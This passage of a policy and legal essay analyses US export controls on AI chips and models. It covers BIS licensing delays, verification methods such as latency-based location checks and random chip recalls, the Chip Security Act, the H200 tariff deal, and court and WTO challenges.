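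Staffing is part of the explanation. BIS has only about 500 employees, according to *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (Timura and Toussaint, 2026), and several of its longest-serving officials have left. In early 2025, BIS also told licensing officers to stop processing applications, and the pause lasted months. According to WXXI News' *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (2026), one current and two former employees said BIS head Jeffrey Kessler personally screens every application because he fears a wrong decision. Kate Koren, who left BIS in January 2026 and co-wrote the CSIS report, blames the administration's failure to choose between restricting trade with China and promoting it.

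The Commerce Department says in its defence that BIS "will no longer rubber-stamp" applications that raise serious security questions. This could justify a slower review of chip sales to China, but it explains less well why some applications get no answer at all, or why the government had not issued any licences for Nvidia's H20 chip by early August 2025, after assuring the company in July that it would.

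### Exceptions and transition periods

The simplest way to shorten the licensing queue is to let low-risk exports go ahead without a licence. ECRA allows Commerce to create licence exceptions, and the AI Diffusion Rule included exceptions for buyers from close allies and for small orders, along with a scheme for approved data centres. Holland & Knight notes that the November 2026 rule on rented chips removed all three. The new rule's own exemptions favour American-owned companies and pre-approved Emirati ones.

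A government that exempts trusted buyers from licensing has to explain how it chose them. Warren objected to giving the Emirati company G42 licence-free access to advanced chips despite reported concerns about diversion to China. She also pointed to Emirati investments in the Trump family's cryptocurrency ventures. The investments do not prove the decision was improper, but published criteria for trusted buyers would make such suspicions easier to settle.

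Smugglers can exploit exceptions for small orders by spreading their purchases across shell companies. Burga pointed out in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* that a smuggler can set up a shell company online within days for a few thousand dollars. Each one could have ordered about 1,700 H100s a year under the Diffusion Rule's exception.

Burga proposed a higher limit for chips with certified security features, such as a way to verify their location. In riskier countries, a buyer could get up to 1,700 H100s a year without a licence if the chips had these features, but only 200 if they didn't. Chipmakers would then have a commercial reason to build the features. BIS did something similar in 2016, when it exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if companies encrypted it to a high standard. The large American cloud providers adopted that standard. BIS has since abolished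 the exception Burga wanted to amend, but it could use the same design in its new licence requirement for Malaysia or Thailand. Burga would not extend it to China or Russia, whose governments have the resources to defeat the security features.

Transition rules protect companies that made plans before a control existed. In October 2022 BIS used a temporary general licence to keep some supply chains running. The January 2025 Diffusion Rule contained a savings clause for goods already in transit, according to JD Supra, and gave approved data centres an extra year to meet some of its security obligations. A savings clause is usually safer than delaying the whole control, because buyers cannot use it to place new orders. But it does little for a factory that needs months to find another supplier. A temporary licence for named activities suits that case better.

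### What verification can do now

Conditional controls work only if someone can check where chips are and who uses them. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examined ten methods that they think the United States could introduce within about a year. They rated each method's effectiveness by how hard it would be for smugglers, shell companies and state-backed buyers to evade. They based these ratings on their own judgement rather than on tests.

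| Method | Who would carry it out | Effectiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Exporter, auditor or BIS | Low | Forged papers |
| On-site inspection | BIS or auditor | High | Expensive; companies can stage equipment |
| Fixed video cameras | BIS or auditor | Medium | AI-generated video |
| Live video tour | BIS or auditor | Medium | AI-generated video |
| Recalling random chips | BIS or auditor picks; owner ships | High | Needs a register of chip owners |
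| Timing a chip's replies | Chipmaker builds it; exporter or user runs it | High | Works only once chips are online |
| Deeper customer checks | Exporter or auditor | Medium | Hidden owners; no monitoring after the sale |
| Audits of customer checks | Auditor and BIS | Medium | Exporters may not report some customers |
| Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Auditor | Low | Front companies |
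| Audits of rented computing power | Cloud company reports to BIS or auditor | Medium | Customers can split work among providers |

Timing a chip's replies is the cheapest way to watch many chips at once. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip answers with a cryptographic key that identifies it. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the time for the round trip sets a limit on the distance:

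maximum distance in kilometres ≈ 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2.

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 8 milliseconds, it is at most about 800 kilometres away and cannot be in China. A slow reply proves much less, because the message may have taken an indirect route. Smugglers could make a chip seem closer than it would over ordinary internet connections by taking control of the server or using unusually fast connections. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is small compared with chipmakers' profits.

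Recalling chips would work without any new technology in them. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. Suppose a company has secretly sent a tenth of its chips to China and cannot get them back in time. If BIS asks for 30 chips, the chance that at least one is missing is

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96 percent.

Data centres already replace broken chips, so a small number of recalls should not disrupt them much. But BIS has no central register of who owns which chip, and foreign resellers might not help build one.

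BIS could not do all this work itself. The administration requested $450 million for the bureau for fiscal 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald say would still leave a gap. They therefore favour independent auditors accredited by BIS, though no accreditation system exists yet. Auditors chosen and paid by exporters would have some reason to be lenient, so BIS would need to recheck a sample of their work.

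None of these methods can reliably show what a chip is computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews estimates that chips with tamper-proof usage meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Software can already recognise AI training from power and network data with 95 percent accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested it on users who are trying to evade detection.

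### A staged inspection

In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three men affiliated with the American server maker Super Micro, including an executive and another senior employee, over an alleged conspiracy to smuggle AI chips to China. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the chips were worth billions of dollars. According to the indictment, as Avellar and Grunewald summarise it, the conspirators used non-working replicas with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for servers they had already shipped to China, and one defendant posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during an inspection.

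If the allegations are true, an inspector who only counted boxes and read labels would have found nothing wrong. Switching on a few servers and checking their cryptographic keys, or recalling random chips, would probably have exposed the replicas. The case is also a reason not to rely on exporters to check their own customers, since the people accused of smuggling worked for the seller.

Officials may also fail to act on suspicions they already have. According to The Vanguard USA, the government has reportedly wanted to put Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, on a restricted list. Warren's letter cites a Reuters report that BIS held off listing more than 100 companies flagged as security risks. Better verification would produce more suspicions, but they would achieve little unless BIS investigated them.

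### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make verification compulsory. Under the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026, Commerce would have one year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to make it possible, "to the maximum extent practicable", to verify whether someone had illegally diverted the chip. Chipmakers would also have to report credible information about diversion.

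The committee defines a mechanism broadly. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that Commerce could choose periodic inspections instead of location checks, and that the bill doesn't require these to be random or unannounced. With advance notice, a company might use replicas like those in the Super Micro case. Rehman also considers the one-year deadline too long, and at recent growth rates, most of the AI computing power sold by the deadline would be sold during that year.

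Liz O'Bagy of the technology industry association TechNet argues that location tracking would raise costs and create new privacy and security risks, and would rather BIS got more money and staff to enforce existing rules. BIS needs both, but more inspectors would still need a practical way to find chips. The privacy objection is weaker for timing checks, which reveal only the broad area a chip is in. Nvidia and other companies had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But on 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require certain cloud customers outside the United States to use its own location software, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

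On 3 December the last congressional leader whose approval was needed agreed to include the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so all three will probably become law.

### Charging for permission

A government that can refuse a licence can also ask for something in return for granting it. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, its second-best AI chip, to China if the US government received 25 percent. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains how the administration carried out this arrangement.

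On 14 January 2026, Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president adjust imports that threaten national security. A day later, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for H200-class chips with case-by-case review. It also required an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips before export. Because the chips are made in Taiwan, they must be imported for testing, and the importer pays the tariff.

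The Bureau of Industry and Security also caps a company's shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half of what it ships to American customers. Production for China must not take factory capacity from American buyers, and the Chinese recipient must screen remote users.

The tariff route matters because section 4815(c) forbids any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application. Opponents of the arrangement seem to have the better argument that the tariff is such a fee, since Trump presented the payment and the permission as one deal. They can also point out that he exempted nearly every domestic use, and that the China-bound chips enter the country only because BIS requires the test. Defenders can say that the tariff is a separate import measure, because it could apply to some chips that stay in the United States and would not apply to chips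 made there and sold to China. No court appears to have interpreted the ban on fees.

A court may never rule on this. Nvidia is the most obvious plaintiff, but if it won, the government could refuse the licences. Two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware in January 2026, but only for access to its records.

The charge also gives the government a financial interest in security decisions. On $1 billion of chips, it collects $250 million if it approves the sale and nothing if it refuses. The payment does not make the chips less useful to China's military. The charge also makes it harder to persuade allies such as the Netherlands to give up sales for security. By late 2026 it was raising little money because Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s.

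### Giving Congress a say

The AI OVERWATCH Act is partly a response to such deals. The bill as introduced would require Commerce to notify congressional committees at least 30 days before approving certain chip exports to China, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. Congress could block the licence by enacting a joint resolution during that time. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026.

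The president can veto a joint resolution, and Congress needs a two-thirds vote in each house to override the veto, so a president who wanted the sale would usually get it. The notice would still force the administration to defend the sale in public before the chips left, and it would not slow new controls, since it applies only to approvals. A stricter law could generally prohibit licences for certain chips unless Congress enacted a resolution approving them, so a sale would fail if Congress did nothing.

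The December version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation newer than the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. During that time, the administration could not offer Blackwell chips to Beijing in a trade negotiation. Eastland reports that the bill also has provisions against Chinese AI companies using chips at that level remotely.

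### How a control should end

An expiry date protects best against abuse, because the control ends unless someone argues for it again. It also suits AI chips, which age quickly. If quarterly sales of AI computing power keep growing 2.5 times a year, they will be about four times as large after 18 months, and a chip that was scarce at the start may matter much less. The drawback is that the other side knows the date. Buyers can rely on stockpiles until then, and the date becomes a bargaining deadline, as it has for the suspended American affiliates rule and Chinese rare-earth rules.

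With a scheduled review, the control continues unless officials decide to end it. This makes the control more credible to the target, which cannot count on it lapsing. The protection against abuse is weaker, since officials can keep a control in place out of habit. Requiring them to publish their reasons or answer to a legislative committee would strengthen that protection.

If a control has stated exit criteria, the target knows what it has to do to get the control lifted. ECRA has a model for this in section 4813(c)(4), which covers countries that the United States has found to support terrorism. To lift that finding, the president can certify that the country's leadership and policies have fundamentally changed, that it does not support terrorism and that it has promised not to in future. Alternatively, the president can certify that it has given no such support for six months and has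 made the same promise.

A chip control could likewise end when foreign suppliers sell an equally good chip in quantity, or ease when inspectors can verify a chip's location. Such criteria make abuse easier to spot, because a government that keeps the control after they are met has to explain why. They also make a promise to lift the control more believable. But they work badly if officials do not yet understand the danger, and companies may meet the wording of a technical test while defeating its purpose.

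Most American controls end only when officials choose to end them. This discretion lets officials correct mistakes quickly, and Lutnick used it to lift the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models after 18 days. But it gives the least protection against abuse. It also makes controls less credible, because a target that thinks officials might change their minds has a strong reason to lobby, bargain or retaliate.

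Discretion can also leave the law unclear, as it did in the eighteen months when Commerce neither enforced nor rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. Greenberg Traurig explains that the rule had absorbed an older licence requirement for some advanced chips, and BIS later had to clarify that companies linked to China still needed licences. Pillsbury reports that in November 2025 Warren asked the head of GAO to decide whether the press release announcing the end of enforcement was itself a rule.

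Chip controls would probably work best with stated criteria for ending them early and an expiry date of about two years. Officials could use the criteria to end a control that had stopped being useful. If they ignored the criteria, they would still have to decide whether to keep the control when it expired. Dropping controls on obsolete chips would also shorten the licensing queue and give BIS more time to review the sales that still matter.

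## What courts, free-speech law and trade law allow

Congress exempted export controls from most ordinary judicial review, but a company can still argue that officials exceeded their statutory powers or violated the Constitution. A foreign government can complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO). These challenges rarely succeed, and resolving them takes far longer than imposing the controls. An Anthropic customer sued over the June 2026 order eleven days after Commerce issued it, and Commerce lifted the order a week later, before any judge ruled.

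### Claims that officials exceeded their powers

The leading case began in July 2020, when Commerce put Changji Esquel, a textile company that runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, China, on the Entity List for using forced labour. The company denied this and sued, arguing that ECRA tells Commerce to list foreign parties under a policy that covers weapons, terrorism, threatening military programmes and attacks on infrastructure. The Act mentions human rights only in a different paragraph.

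Because of ECRA's exemption, the company could not use the Administrative Procedure Act. It had to show that Commerce had acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its powers. Judge Katsas set out the test in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), a ruling of the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. A plaintiff must prove three things:

- Congress has not expressly ruled out review of the claim;
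- no other procedure exists for reviewing it;
- the agency plainly exceeded its powers and broke a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory".

An ordinary misreading of the statute is not enough for such a claim to succeed. The judges repeated an older description of this kind of claim as "essentially a Hail Mary pass", meaning a desperate attempt that is unlikely to work. They refused to suspend the listing because ECRA lets Commerce take any other necessary action not prohibited by law, and no provision clearly prohibits listing human-rights abusers. They also gave the government extra deference because the case involved foreign policy and national security.

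Changji Esquel also argued that Commerce had ignored its own regulation, which requires "specific and articulable facts" for a listing. The judges doubted that breaking a regulation could ever support an *ultra vires* claim. Their doubt would have helped the government defend the Anthropic order, because the worldwide order seemed to ignore section 744.22's limit to certain countries, and that limit is only in a regulation. A court would be more likely to enforce the requirement that several departments first identify an emerging technology, because it is in ECRA itself.

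Courts have since become less willing to defer to agencies in general. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that judges must decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means. Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, thinks this could threaten BIS's broad use of the term "national security", but expects courts to uphold most Entity List decisions anyway. That seems right, because *Loper Bright* interpreted a section of the Administrative Procedure Act that ECRA exempts export controls from.

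The government has tried to extend the exemption to other trade measures. In March 2025 the State Department declared that all federal efforts to control cross-border transfers of goods, services, data and technology are a "foreign affairs function", which the Administrative Procedure Act partly exempts. Lawyers quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review* said judges would decide whether the declaration had any effect. The declaration changes little for controls under ECRA, but it could matter for Commerce's emergency-powers rules, such as those restricting Chinese connected vehicles.

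### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. It had built its product on Fable 5, and its developers included Canadians working from Canada. On 23 June 2026 it sued the government in federal court in Washington, asking the court to set the order aside and suspend it in the meantime. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic was not a party. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports that Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, asked what would stop the government from doing the same to OpenAI.

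Legion alleged that the order went beyond ECRA, IEEPA and the Administrative Procedure Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that it also argued that no export classification covers access to a model hosted in the cloud. BIS can send an "is informed" letter about an unlisted item, which weakens that argument. The claim under the Administrative Procedure Act would probably have failed, because the D.C. Circuit in the Changji Esquel case had treated such claims as barred.

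Legion's better argument was that using a model remotely is not an export. Critics of the order often cite the Remote Access Security Act in support, arguing that the House would hardly have needed to pass it if ECRA already covered remote use. But Changji Esquel made a similar argument about a pending human rights bill, and the judges answered that legislators may simply want to settle a dispute, and that a bill Congress has not enacted cannot create a clear legal command.

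Legion dropped the case after Commerce lifted the order, Sawicki reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (2026). That left no ruling against the government, which can therefore send a similar letter to another developer. Courts sometimes decide a case after the dispute has ended if the same plaintiff is likely to face the same problem again and it would again end too quickly for a court to review. But somebody has to keep the lawsuit going, and a small company that has its model back has little reason to pay for that.

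### Informational materials

ECRA also contains an express prohibition that Legion could use. Under section 4813(b) of the U.S. Code, Commerce may not control the export of any item that IEEPA's section 203(b) protects. The protected items include "information or informational materials" in any format, such as publications, films, photographs, artworks and news feeds. Congress added this protection, known as the Berman Amendment, in 1988 and broadened it in 1994. The president can override a related protection for donations such as food and medicine, but section 4813(b) provides no override for information.

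Section 4813(b) applies the Berman Amendment's limit to the statute on which the EAR rest, although the essay in Harvard Law Review describes it as a limit that the EAR lack. The essay also notes that a model and its answers are arguably informational materials, and that Legion argued this in its complaint.

The argument has some force because IEEPA's protection for informational materials applies regardless of format, and its list of examples is open-ended. A model's weights are a file of numbers, and its answers are mostly text. In 2020 federal judges blocked parts of President Trump's attempt to ban TikTok under IEEPA, partly because the app's users exchange videos and other informational materials. A judge could treat a chatbot's answers similarly.

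Commerce could point out that Treasury's sanctions rules protect only material that already exists, and a model generates its answer only after the customer asks. If a court accepted that reading, model weights could qualify for protection more easily than answers. The Berman Amendment also does not protect material controlled for national security under the Export Administration Act of 1979. Commerce could argue that controls under ECRA, which replaced that act, should be treated the same way.

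The most serious problem for Legion is that much of what BIS controls is information. Designs for a chipmaking machine are documents, yet section 4812 requires the president to prohibit "unauthorized technology transfers". Just Security gives the example of a model that writes code for a missile guidance system. If free-speech law protected every answer a model gives, a foreign buyer could legally get technical information from a chatbot that an American engineer is not allowed to email.

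A court would therefore have to distinguish general information from controlled technology. It could protect a summary of a court case and still let Commerce control a missile design. That distinction would count against the June order, which covered every answer, including Legion's legal drafts. But the plaintiff would have to show that the prohibition was clear, and the uncertain meaning of "informational materials" would favour the government.

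### The encryption cases

In the 1990s two academics used the First Amendment's protection of free speech to challenge export controls on encryption software. Their cases are still the closest precedents for a control on model weights, though neither produced a final ruling that the controls were unconstitutional.

#### Bernstein

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code and a paper explaining the method. The State Department told him that the program was a munition and that he needed a licence. Bernstein sued in 1995. The next year, President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department, and the case became a challenge to the EAR.

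In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. Requiring a licence to publish it was therefore a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before it happens. American courts accept such licensing only if officials have limited discretion and must decide quickly, and a court can promptly review a refusal. The EAR failed this test because an application referred to the president had no deadline and an applicant could get no meaningful judicial review.

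The majority stressed that it was not ruling all software expressive. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion in September 1999 so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. In January 2000 the government relaxed the rules on publishing encryption source code, and the rehearing never happened. A trial judge dismissed the remaining claims in 2003.

#### Junger

Peter Junger, who taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University, wanted to post encryption programs on a website. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that most of them needed a licence, although he could export a printed book chapter containing source code without one. A trial judge ruled for the government, reasoning that encryption code is mainly functional.

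The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in April 2000. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers exchange ideas through it. But source code can also make a computer do something, so the judges chose a less demanding test than the one for censorship of opinions. The government would have to show that the harm was real, that the control served an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and that it restricted no more speech than necessary. The judges sent the case back because the rules had changed, so they never decided whether the encryption controls passed this test.

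#### What this means for model weights

The cases support treating source code as speech, but the government may still be able to control it if the danger is real and the control is no broader than necessary. EFF, a digital rights group that fought the encryption controls, argues more broadly that restrictions on access to AI models raise the same constitutional concerns as those controls.

Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code, because people don't read them to learn ideas and mostly want them for what they do when a computer runs them. But researchers study, modify and share weights, and publish them as part of communicating their results. If a court treated weights as speech at all, it would probably apply the test from *Junger*, so the outcome would depend heavily on the government's evidence. A control on weights that demonstrably help people attack computer networks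 would have a good chance of being upheld. A rule based only on how much computing power went into training would be more doubtful, because computing power is a poor measure of the harm a particular model could do.

An order forbidding a scientist to publish a paper about training methods would be the hardest to defend against a free-speech challenge, since the paper is plainly speech. An order forbidding a developer to publish its weights would also be very vulnerable, because it resembles the licensing requirement in Bernstein. A private sale of weights to one foreign company is harder to treat as public debate. The developer of a hosted model publishes only the model's answers, though American users might claim a right to receive them. Exports of chips and lithography machines raise almost no free-speech question.

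Some of the procedural faults that the *Bernstein* majority criticised remain. Officials have no fixed deadline once an application reaches the president. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Appeals and Judicial Review* (2026), a company can appeal certain decisions to the head of the bureau within 45 days, but the rules require an answer only "within a reasonable time" and make that answer final. The decision stays in force during the appeal unless the head of the bureau suspends it. Companies cannot use this procedure to challenge new regulations or decisions about removal from the Entity List.

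### Retaliation and secret evidence

A company can also argue that officials used a security power to punish its speech. Anthropic argued this in its dispute with the Pentagon over the supply-chain designation. In February and March 2026, the government had also told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

About six months later, a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic, finding that its products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026), *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. Of the evidence the government had submitted to justify its actions, the judge wrote, "The record is slim" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of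 War*, 2026).

The D.C. Circuit took the opposite view of a parallel designation under another law. On 25 September a divided panel ruled that national security concerns justified excluding Anthropic's models from the Pentagon's supply chain (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Judges can disagree about how far to trust the government even when the company and the dispute are the same. The California ruling still shows that a constitutional claim can lead a court to examine officials' reasons, which an *ultra vires* claim rarely does. Anthropic could have made the same argument against the June export order, since some critics suspected a similar motive, but it chose to negotiate.

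Since October 2020, the government has been able to give classified information to the judge in cases about the EAR without showing it to the other side, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Sharing for Purposes of Judicial Review* (2020). This protects intelligence sources and gives officials less excuse for offering a court no evidence. But a company's lawyers cannot point out mistakes in documents they have not seen. An error is more likely to go unnoticed in a technical claim about an AI model, because the developer's engineers may be the people best able to spot it.

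### The tariff ruling

On 20 February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court limited another broad trade power in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. President Trump had used IEEPA to put tariffs on goods from nearly every country, and the government argued that the power to "regulate" imports included taxing them. Six of the nine justices disagreed. They reasoned that tariffs are taxes, that the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress, and that Congress uses explicit words when it lends that power to the president.

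Chief Justice Roberts and two other justices also applied the "major questions" doctrine, under which judges expect clear words from Congress before reading a statute to give the executive an extraordinary power. They were wary because no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in the law's first half century, and they refused to make an exception for emergencies. Three other justices reached the same result through an ordinary reading of the text, so the major questions part of the opinion had no majority.

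Ordinary chip controls look safe under this ruling. ECRA expressly directs the president to control exports, and the justices listed prohibiting exports among the powers that IEEPA grants. The doctrine is more useful against unprecedented controls such as the June order, where a challenger could argue that a power to control exports does not clearly include a power to decide who may use an online service.

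The government would answer that tariffs are a special case. Chief Justice Roberts acknowledged that Congress may want to give presidents wide authority in foreign affairs, and he based much of his argument on Congress's exclusive power to tax. The government could also cite the *ultra vires* test, which did not apply to the tariffs. Doubt about what Congress meant helps the agency under that test but helps the challenger under the major questions doctrine. The Supreme Court has not said which approach should prevail for a control under ECRA.

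The justices also noted that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. This gives opponents of the 25 percent charge on Nvidia's H200 chips a second argument, besides ECRA's ban on licence fees. The charge is formally an import tariff, but a court that looked at the whole arrangement could treat it as an export tax.

Even this successful challenge was slow. Although the Court expedited the case, it ruled 324 days after Trump announced the worldwide tariffs. At their recent growth rate, quarterly sales of AI computing power would more than double in that time.

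### Trade law

Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main WTO treaty on goods, generally forbids members to prohibit or restrict exports to one another, including through export licences. It allows export taxes, which the US Constitution forbids. Article I also requires members to treat all other members' trade equally, which is hard to reconcile with a presumption of denial for one country and a presumption of approval for another.

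Article XXI, the security exception, lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances. These include trade in goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment, and "war or other emergency in international relations". The United States has long argued that each government alone decides whether its action qualifies.

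This view has some historical support. In 1949 the GATT members rejected Czechoslovakia's complaint about American export controls by 17 votes to 1, and one delegate argued that every country must be the final judge of its own security. The words "which it considers" also support this view, and governments might leave a treaty that let trade lawyers overrule their defence policy.

WTO panels have taken a narrower view of the security defence since 2019. In a case about Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods in transit, the panel held that it could check for itself whether an emergency existed. The government could then judge what was necessary, as long as it acted in good faith and its measure had a plausible connection to the emergency. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine were close to war. In December 2022, panels rejected the American security defence for steel and aluminium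 tariffs and for labelling rules on goods from Hong Kong because they found no emergency that was grave enough.

#### China's complaint

China filed its complaint about the American chip controls on 12 December 2022, 66 days after BIS released them. According to Jaffe (2026), in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, China has since expanded the complaint three times, most recently in January 2025, but no panel has heard the case. China says the American control list covers about 2,800 items, compared with about 1,800 under international agreements. It also objects that American rules force other countries' companies to join the restrictions.

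China mainly argues that the real motive for the American controls is economic. It cites ECRA's policy statement, which lists keeping American leadership in science, technology and manufacturing among the aims of export control. China also criticises the procedure in its trade complaint, because BIS brought the October 2022 rule into force before considering comments. American courts mostly accept that speed for interim final rules.

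Jaffe calls the legality of security-based export controls under the GATT "a surprisingly close call", both on whether they break the basic obligations and on whether Article XXI would excuse them. Many people assume the controls are lawful. No GATT or WTO body has ever found that export controls violate those obligations, but Jaffe finds that none has soundly explained why they would not. South Korea's 2019 complaint about Japan's export controls on chipmaking chemicals could have produced such an explanation, but the two governments settled.

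Under the panels' approach, the United States would probably do best to rely on the exception for military supply. BIS has described how advanced chips help China modernise its armed forces, and the exception covers indirect supply. An emergency would be harder to prove, because a panel has already found that tensions over Hong Kong were not serious enough. The American case has also weakened since Washington began approving H200 sales in return for a 25 percent payment to the Treasury, because a panel could reasonably question why sales said to be dangerous are allowed on those terms.

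A Chinese victory at the WTO would have little immediate effect. The losing party could appeal to the Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019, and the ruling would not become binding while the appeal was unheard. China also has reason not to argue for a narrow reading of Article XXI. It lost a WTO case over earlier limits on rare-earth exports in 2014, and it would need a broad reading to defend the export licences it has required since April 2025.

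### Drafting a fast power that courts can review

None of these rules prevents a government from acting on the first day. They mostly affect whether it can justify the action later, and a statute can help it prepare that justification without delaying the order.

Officials could write a short finding before they sign an order, naming the item, the statutory provision, the danger and the facts behind it. They should have worked out these points already, so writing them down should take hours, not weeks. Moloney similarly recommends that BIS give companies on the Entity List factual reasons and cite the exact part of ECRA it relies on. To write a finding for the Anthropic order, officials would have had to explain why a risk from certain intelligence services required a ban on every foreign user. A finding would also help in a trade dispute, because a panel looks for a plausible link between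 the measure and a security interest.

The law could require officials to preserve the evidence they had when they made the decision. A court could then judge the decision on what they knew, without having to rely on reasons that lawyers found afterwards. If the evidence is classified, the judge could see all of it, and the company could get a summary detailed enough to answer the technical claims.

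Courts should review an order soon after it takes effect. If ECRA had guaranteed a hearing within fourteen days, a judge would have heard the Anthropic case by 26 June, while the restrictions on Fable 5 were still in force. The order could remain binding until the ruling, so an attacker would gain nothing from the lawsuit. A judge who found the reasons inadequate could first give officials a few days to provide better ones. Judges are poorly placed to rate a model's hacking ability, but they can tell whether officials tested the model, compared it with others and considered a narrower order.

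Orders against publishing weights or research need stronger safeguards, because they restrict speech most directly. A statute could let officials stop publication for a few days, but require them to go to court and prove the danger to extend the order. A court might reject even a temporary stop, because it is still a prior restraint. But waiting for a judge could also do the most harm in these cases, because published weights cannot be recalled.
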